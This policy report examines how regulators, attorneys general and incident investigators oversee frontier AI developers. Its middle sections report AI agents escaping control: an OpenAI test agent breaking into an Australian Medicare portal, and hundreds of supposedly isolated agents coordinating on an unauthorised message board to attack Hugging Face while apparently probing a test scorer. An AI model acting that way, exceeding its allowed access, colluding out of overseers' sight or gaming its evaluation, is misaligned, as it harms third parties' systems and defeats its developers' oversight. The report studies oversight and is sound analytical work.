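Audits cost a state almost nothing if the developer pays for them, but their main weakness is that an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers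 had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

Frontier AI auditors may be even more dependent on their clients than those in Gujarat. There are only a handful of large developers, so an auditor who loses one loses a good part of the market. Their audits also have no equivalent of a pollution reading, which someone else can easily repeat. Illinois could reduce this dependence when its audits begin in 2028 by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on developers. New York already charges developers for its oversight office, so collecting the fee should not be difficult.

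Record-keeping requirements make violations easier to prove. If a developer must keep its test results and agent logs for several years, an investigator can check what happened long after employees have forgotten or left. Storing the files costs little, but the company's lawyers may influence what goes into them, and the office still has to obtain them and find someone who can understand them.

Finally, offices can share work. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general joined Bonta in writing to 12 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. A company that might ignore one state has to take most of the country seriously, and the states can divide up documents and share experts. But lawsuits, unlike letters, cost money, and each office may wait for another to pay. Joint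 cases also need agreement between elected officials of both parties, which is easier to get on protecting children than on the safety of unreleased models.

### What workplace inspections achieved

No experiment has tested enforcement against AI developers, but there is good evidence from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

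The regulator chose which workplaces to inspect at random, so safer employers could not have selected themselves into the inspected group. This makes the study much better evidence of reduced harm than anything available for AI. But it measured only the inspected workplaces, so it does not show whether the threat of inspection made others safer.

Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examined press releases that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 2009 about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, about $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had committed very similar violations, so Johnson could attribute later differences between their neighbours to the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have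 needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

This is encouraging for any office with few inspectors, but it may not carry over well to AI. The employers Johnson studied were mostly local businesses that seldom appeared in the news, and they seem to have cared a lot about how their workers would react. OpenAI is in the news every day, so one more critical story probably has less effect. OSHA also had inspectors to find the violations it publicised, and they knew what a missing guard rail looked like, whereas nobody has an equally clear checklist for a frontier model.

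AI regulators do have the large advantage of overseeing few companies. Workplace inspectors are responsible for millions of sites and can visit only a small fraction of them each year, but even a team of ten could examine every frontier developer annually if it had the right to enter and enough skill to understand what it found.

### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), at that level the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI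 did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and found no ambiguity. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

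No public action followed. The office may have looked into the claim and found nothing, or it may have decided that a $1m fine did not justify a dispute over one sentence. OpenAI's only known response on the substance was the clarification already in the report it released with the model. The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a company has broken a promise it wrote itself.

SB 53's reporting threshold is another limit. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had once opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted a narrow definition of the incidents that would count. OpenAI may have changed its mind, and it may also have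 expected a stricter law and hoped to influence the wording.

### Attorneys general and older laws

Attorneys general have put more pressure on OpenAI by using laws that predate modern AI. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage because OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit based in California, needed their approval to restructure. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they told the company to "amplify safety" in a letter to its board that September.

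Bonta later signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The details come from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of a Politico report. OpenAI had already set up a safety committee in 2024, so the agreement mostly made a voluntary arrangement mandatory. The commitment applies to models that OpenAI sells everywhere, so it reaches much further than most state orders. But the agreement did not prevent the July attack, and attorneys general can rarely use this kind of leverage, because few developers need a charity regulator's permission for anything. A coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups thought Bonta had settled for too little and asked him to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI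 Coalition* (2026)).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, in what his office called the first such lawsuit by a state. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers while marketing it to the public, including children. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, but did not say that the lawsuits had prompted any of these protections.

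Other attorneys general concentrated on the attack itself. A coalition that included Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

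Bonta sued on 16 November, about ten weeks after opening the investigation, which is fast for a case of this size. His claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and tested dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, giving up those profits could matter far more than any fine under SB 53.

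The investigation led OpenAI to admit to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the state has learned little else. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Bonta's complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. He also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the company has weakened the source of evidence that takes the state the least work to use.

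OpenAI says it has cooperated and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The second point is fair, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches. No court has tested any of the allegations. The stricter safeguards OpenAI adopted after the attack presumably affect its models wherever it sells them, but it began that work before the lawsuit.

California also has a financial interest in going easy on OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366bn in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that an independently elected attorney general may be better able to resist that pressure than an office that answers to the governor.

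### Italy's cases against OpenAI and DeepSeek

European data protection authorities started earlier than the American states. Italy's authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks. To restore it, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data in training and introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily.

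The age check applied to users in Italy, while people across Europe could use the new form to object to their data being used for training. In the same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The company may have been planning that setting anyway, so the European changes are safer to credit to the Garante.

The Garante was less successful at punishing OpenAI. It announced a €15m fine in December 2024, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and was not open enough with users. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

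The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024. The court held that Italy's authority, the Garante, should then have handed over its file, even though the alleged violations happened before that recognition. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the other authorities had already sent their files to Ireland and only the Garante continued its own case.

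On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European data law did not apply to it. Because DeepSeek had no European base, the Garante faced no rival authority, but it also had no European office to fine. The order took effect at once, and DeepSeek could appeal to an ordinary court (Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)), but no court ruling on it appears to be public.

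DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people who already had it could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante had no legal power to make internet providers block the site, although Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football matches and illegal betting. Since Italians could still open DeepSeek in a browser, the Cross-Border Data Forum's description of it as effectively excluded from Italy seems too strong.

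Another Italian authority got further with DeepSeek by asking for less. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI had properly warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes make. All three agreed to binding commitments, and the authority closed the cases without finding a violation. The companies put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows, and DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. However, such warnings cost companies very little, and warnings in Italian don't help users elsewhere.

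### Ireland as Europe's privacy regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission became one of the most important technology regulators in the world because so many companies had put their European headquarters in Dublin. Since 2018 it has led GDPR cases against Meta, Google, Apple and others on behalf of the whole EU. In 2021, when its budget was about €19m, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases sent to Ireland remained unresolved.

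Critics say Ireland's Data Protection Commission is lenient as well as slow. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50m for telling users too little about their data, and the following year the other European authorities pushed the fine up to €225m. In 2023 they made it add a fine to an order against Meta that had none. That fine was €1.2bn, then the largest under the GDPR. A company can choose this regulator by opening an office in Ireland. PPC Land treats the OpenAI ruling as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement, because OpenAI gained a new lead authority while the Italian case was still under way.

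The Commission's defenders reply that fines are the wrong measure. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted almost a year. When Meta started training, it gave users clearer notices, made it easier to object and removed some identifying details. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently.

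These are among the clearest cases of a public body changing what an AI developer does. Meta gave up nearly a year of training on data it wanted, and the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the regulator directly. The changes applied only in Europe, because a company can leave Europeans' posts out of its training data and keep everyone else's. The Commission probably succeeded partly because both companies had large European businesses to protect and partly because it acted before or soon after training started.

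The defenders' answer is weaker for violations that are already over. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in 2022, before any regulator had looked at it, so the Irish authority can't negotiate a pause in that training. By March 2026 no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Other companies therefore still don't know whether OpenAI's way of training on personal data was legal.

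### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Act avoids Ireland's problem by putting general-purpose models under the AI Office in Brussels, wherever in Europe a developer is based. National authorities deal with most other AI systems. The Office has been able to use its powers over developers since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But if the Office is slow, no national regulator can take over the case.

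The European Commission first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

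This approach needs few staff. The Office could identify the missing summaries without investigating, and the companies must now explain themselves. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, so it has more reason to answer fully than OpenAI seems to have felt it had in California. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then test the model.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic news site Arab48. It reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and notes that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law. It also says all 30 or so companies were answering questions about safety, but Mondaq's account, which separates the two sets, is more detailed and probably more reliable. No company has publicly attributed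 a change to the requests. The simplest early test will be how many of the 30 publish their summaries.

Companies may have more to fear from the Office's orders than from its fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than paying a fine. This fits the Italian case, in which a few weeks offline led to changes in ChatGPT, while the €15m fine ultimately had no effect.

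The Office will also need political support to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Commission intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890m fine on Google under a different law. If developers expect Washington to block large fines, p falls for all of them, whatever the AI Act allows. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. After four months, the Office had apparently not announced a fine, a corrective order or a compulsory test of any model.

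## Reporting and investigating incidents that cross borders

Regulators can act only on incidents they hear about. When an AI agent breaks into a computer in another country, the developer may be the only one able to know. For anything to improve, the developer first has to notice what its agent did and tell somebody. Then somebody has to find out why it happened and warn others who are vulnerable to the same attack. Finally, the developer or the victim has to change how it operates.

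Small public bodies can do very little to detect incidents. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. CAISI's $10m a year would pay for less than three weeks of that search.

A local body can do the most during the investigation, because part of the evidence is in its own country. The developer has the record of what the agent did, but the victim has the logs of the computer the agent broke into. A government can search its own computers without asking anyone, and it can invite the company to explain itself in public. Once investigators know the cause, they can warn others with little more than an email.

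### The Medicare breach

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

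| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, Services Australia and, from the 15th, the Australian Signals Directorate |

Some accounts give slightly different dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because it was still the previous day in California.

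Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had merely emailed a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the victim's time. But a short warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the vulnerability while OpenAI kept checking.

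The government was slow as well. Its systems had not detected the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine that failure, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email in a daily sweep of the mailbox. A weekend then passed, and the agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived.

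IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the national auditor found Services Australia had processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. Those cases involved personal information and followed a different procedure, but they suggest that the agency might have been slow to act even if OpenAI had emailed earlier.

The Australian AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. On Saturday 19 September an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had told the institute, and suggested doing so on Monday "as we will get asked when they were advised". By then the agency had confirmed the flaw and closed the portal, so the institute missed the stage when its knowledge of agents would have helped most. Australia could fix this cheaply, without a new law, by giving every developer one emergency contact and having that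 office alert the institute.

### What the reporting laws would have required

Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents when the breach occurred. California and the EU did, and New York's was due to start in January 2027. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act, and the EU rules as described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

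| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; infringements of fundamental rights |
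| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
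| Published | No, only an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No, only an anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| Passed abroad | Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients | The office may send it to "other governmental entities" | National authorities within the EU |
| Covers the Medicare breach | No | No | Possibly |

California's SB 53 did not cover the Medicare breach because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1bn. The closest category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but the agent is only known to have got round the Australian portal's defences, not OpenAI's. New York copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so its much shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference even if its law had been in force.

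The EU rules come closest. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so an incident during a test inside the company could count. OpenAI has signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which also treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the model. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack.

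OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, however, because the victim was outside the EU and the breach may not have been serious enough. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI could reasonably have cited such an assessment as a reason not to report. It is not publicly known whether the company told the AI Office anything.

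If the breach had qualified under all three laws and they had all been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York, 17 August in Brussels and 27 August in California, all at least two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But none of those reports would have gone to Australia, and none of the laws clearly requires the recipient to pass a report on to the country where the harm occurred. New York's office might have had the power to do so, because the state's act does not say whether "other governmental entities" include foreign ones.

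All three deadlines also start only once the company knows about the incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. They may even slightly discourage companies from looking for incidents. The EU code partly guards against this. Companies that sign it must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These measures would not have helped here, because no outsider had noticed the breach either.

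### Confidential reports and near misses

No public body appears to have said how many incident reports it has received. California collects them through Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which gave no figure in August 2026. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The EU's standard reporting form dates from November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, but the Commission does not seem to have published a count either.

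Some secrecy is sensible because a report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, but California's protection goes well beyond that. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and legislators may receive versions in which companies have blacked out what they call trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the reports' consequences are unclear. The emergency office must review reports from developers, but the law doesn't require it to investigate the incident or warn anyone.

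Publishing the number of reports each quarter would reveal no secrets and would take an official an hour or so. Even a count of zero would be useful, because after a year in which several developers lost control of agents, it would strongly suggest that the threshold is too high. Even the Hugging Face attack did not reach California's threshold.

A lower threshold would also catch near misses, which the EU code defines as cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Medicare breach is a good example, because the same method used on a server with patient records could have exposed millions of people. Companies that sign the code have to include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to them.

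*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats this as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Others include whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after they report. Aviation has long kept near misses separate from accidents. Since 1976, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

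An AI version might suit a small institute, since it needs a secure mailbox and a few people who understand agents. It would also receive many trivial reports, so the staff would have to be good at spotting the few that matter.

### What Australia obtained in public

Australia set up a taskforce to review the breach and began a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency. The public learned more from parliament's joint select committee on AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States in October to answer its questions. An Australian committee has little practical power over an executive in San Francisco, so OpenAI probably sent him to repair its reputation and keep its business in Australia.

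Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting. By then, it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

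The committee also asked Anthropic. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company knew of no similar cases involving Australian government sites. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents in Australia. Neither answer is easy to check from Canberra, and the committee had no access to the transcripts that would confirm OpenAI's.

The emails and text messages came out because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and they filled in some of what ministers had left out. In September Marles had described the agent's contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two state bodies as "entirely normal". According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from that institute shortly before it broke into the portal. The messages also show that Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without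 mutual agreement. A victim may have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet, which is an argument for having somebody else investigate.

The hearing's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. Kwon said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information, and to use the right channels. This seems to be a direct response to Australia's complaints, but so far it is only a promise. OpenAI's timetable for publishing incidents can't be credited to the hearing, because Australian officials were already discussing news reports of the timetable on 18 September, before the public knew about the breach. According to those reports, OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

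The effects inside Australia are clearer. The agency closed the portal, and the minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and has been considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. The most useful rule would require any developer that sells in Australia to notify the Australian government directly when its model breaks into a computer there. Australia could then stop relying on a foreign regulator to report the incident, and the burden on developers would be small.

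### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

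METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Other developers can use this finding about the cause when they design their own tests.

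The private investigation had advantages. The reports came out 44 days after the attack ended, whereas a government inquiry into a plane crash often takes more than a year. The investigators also understood agents better than most officials do. A public investigator could have hired the same experts, but would first have needed the budget and the authority.

A public investigator would mainly have added the right to choose the questions. When the three reports appeared, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and Australia would not learn of it for another two. The published investigations covered the July attack, and it isn't known whether METR or Redwood knew about the Medicare breach. An investigator with the power to demand every similar case could have asked OpenAI for a list and alerted the victims. In California's later investigation, such a demand uncovered losses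 of control that OpenAI had not made public.

A public investigator could also have questioned employees under oath, compared OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's, and made recommendations to the whole industry. OpenAI could decide which of METR's conclusions to act on, and nobody had a duty to check a year later whether it had done so.

Several public bodies have since opened inquiries. California's inquiry ended in a lawsuit, and other state attorneys general have demanded answers. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the breach. The FTC has confirmed a wider inquiry into AI developers, according to Reuters, though Axios reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. In Australia, the taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime.

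Most of these inquiries are meant to find someone to hold responsible. This is legitimate, but it gives a company's lawyers good reason to say as little as possible. It is also poorly suited to some questions. The operator of the next portal needs to know how the agent got in, even if a prosecutor only needs to know whether anybody at OpenAI intended the breach.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

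The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best-known American body that investigates accidents without punishing anyone. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It has around 400 staff and a budget of about $140m a year. It investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

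The board's power comes from investigating accidents. It can't write safety rules, fine airlines or ground aircraft, but its staff can enter accident sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas. They work out the probable cause, publish the evidence and make recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, usually a regulator or a company. The secretary of transportation must answer recommendations in writing within 90 days. The secretary can reject them, but the board publishes the answer.

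The board has too few experts to understand every aircraft, so it uses a "party system" in which manufacturers, airlines and unions supply technical staff to work under its direction. They may not send lawyers. Critics object that this lets a manufacturer help investigate its own product, but the board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a door panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists. METR and Redwood had no comparable power over OpenAI, because the company controlled the evidence they needed.

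The board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That is an impressive rate for a body that can't compel anyone, but it somewhat overstates the board's influence. Recipients may have planned some of the changes anyway, and the figure counts a small change to a manual as much as an expensive new system. It also doesn't reflect how long the changes took.

Some important recommendations took more than a decade to become mandatory. In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. The board then urged automatic controls that could stop a train when its driver failed to. Congress made such a system compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. In 1996 a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed all 230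 people aboard. The board soon recommended filling tanks with a gas that would not burn, but the FAA did not require airlines to reduce the danger in this way until 2008.

In both cases the industry objected to the cost, and the delay ended only when someone with legal power imposed a rule. The board kept the evidence in public view until then, which may well have made the eventual rules stronger, but it could not prevent the deaths that happened in the meantime.

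### What AI investigators would still need

A body investigating AI incidents could be much smaller than the NTSB, which handles well over a thousand aviation accidents a year. If it investigated ten serious incidents a year with 20 specialists, each costing $300,000 including overheads, it would need $6m a year. That is less than CAISI's present budget, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

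Finding out that an incident has happened is the harder problem. A plane crash is difficult to hide, and operators must notify the board immediately, but an AI agent can break into a server without the server's owner noticing. Without a broad duty to report, an investigator of AI incidents would hear mostly about cases that developers chose to disclose or victims happened to notice.

Investigators also need evidence that survives the accident. Regulations require airliners to carry flight recorders and specify what the recorders must capture. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach because it had kept records of its agents' runs, but those were the company's own records. The EU code requires companies to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. That helps only if the company recognised the incident while the logs still existed.

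People will speak more freely if the report can't be used against them. American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits over damages, although the underlying facts can still be presented in court. The European Commission says reporting a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That offers some reassurance but much less protection than the American rule, so companies facing lawsuits in several states have little reason to rely on it.

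The NTSB's recommendations on aircraft can also become binding, because the FAA can turn them into rules. No US federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. The EU is better placed, because the AI Office could receive a recommendation and order a developer to follow it. But the office would then be both investigator and regulator, and might be slow to report that its own oversight had failed. Congress separated investigation from regulation in transport partly for that reason.

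Even the NTSB's independence is less secure than it used to be. Its five members serve fixed five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The leaders of the US federal testing centre for AI have even less protection.

Aviation also has established rules for the problem Australia faced. Under an international agreement dating from 1951, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. They also supply information that the lead investigator could not get alone. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and an American official would have been responsible for helping it obtain OpenAI's records.

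No such agreement exists for AI. Australia and the United States could make one between themselves without waiting for a treaty, and the international network of AI institutes could draft the procedure. The agreement would still depend on the US government being willing to help a foreign government examine an American company, and the dispute over British access to new models suggests that this willingness could change within weeks.

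## What earlier public health bodies achieved with little money or power

Like transport investigators, public health agencies have had to rely on persuasion, and they have done so for more than a century. Their results are easier to judge because governments count births and deaths. Some agencies with very small staffs had famous successes, although historians and economists still argue about how much credit the agencies deserve.

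### Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry

In 1900 the United States had no general federal law on food and drug safety. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills on the subject between 1879 and 1906, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Harvey Wiley ran the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, which could analyse food but not stop its sale.

In 1902 Congress gave Wiley $5,000, less than $200,000 in today's money, to test food preservatives on volunteers (FDA, *Harvey Wiley*). Teams of twelve young men, many of them chemists, ate only what the bureau served them, with large doses of a preservative such as borax, formaldehyde or sodium benzoate. They measured the water they drank and handed over their bodily waste for analysis (Junod 2002, *The Poison Squad Revisited*).

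The trials were weak science because the groups were tiny and the doses very large. The men reported temporary ill effects but finished in fine health, which people later credited to regular, nutritious meals. Ira Remsen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, led an effort to reproduce the studies and questioned some of Wiley's conclusions.

The experiments worked very well as publicity. Reporters who could not get formal interviews questioned the cook through a basement window, and a Washington Post journalist named the volunteers the "Poison Squad". The public had taken little interest in nearly two decades of draft food laws, and the bureau's scientists were amazed when people suddenly joined the debate.

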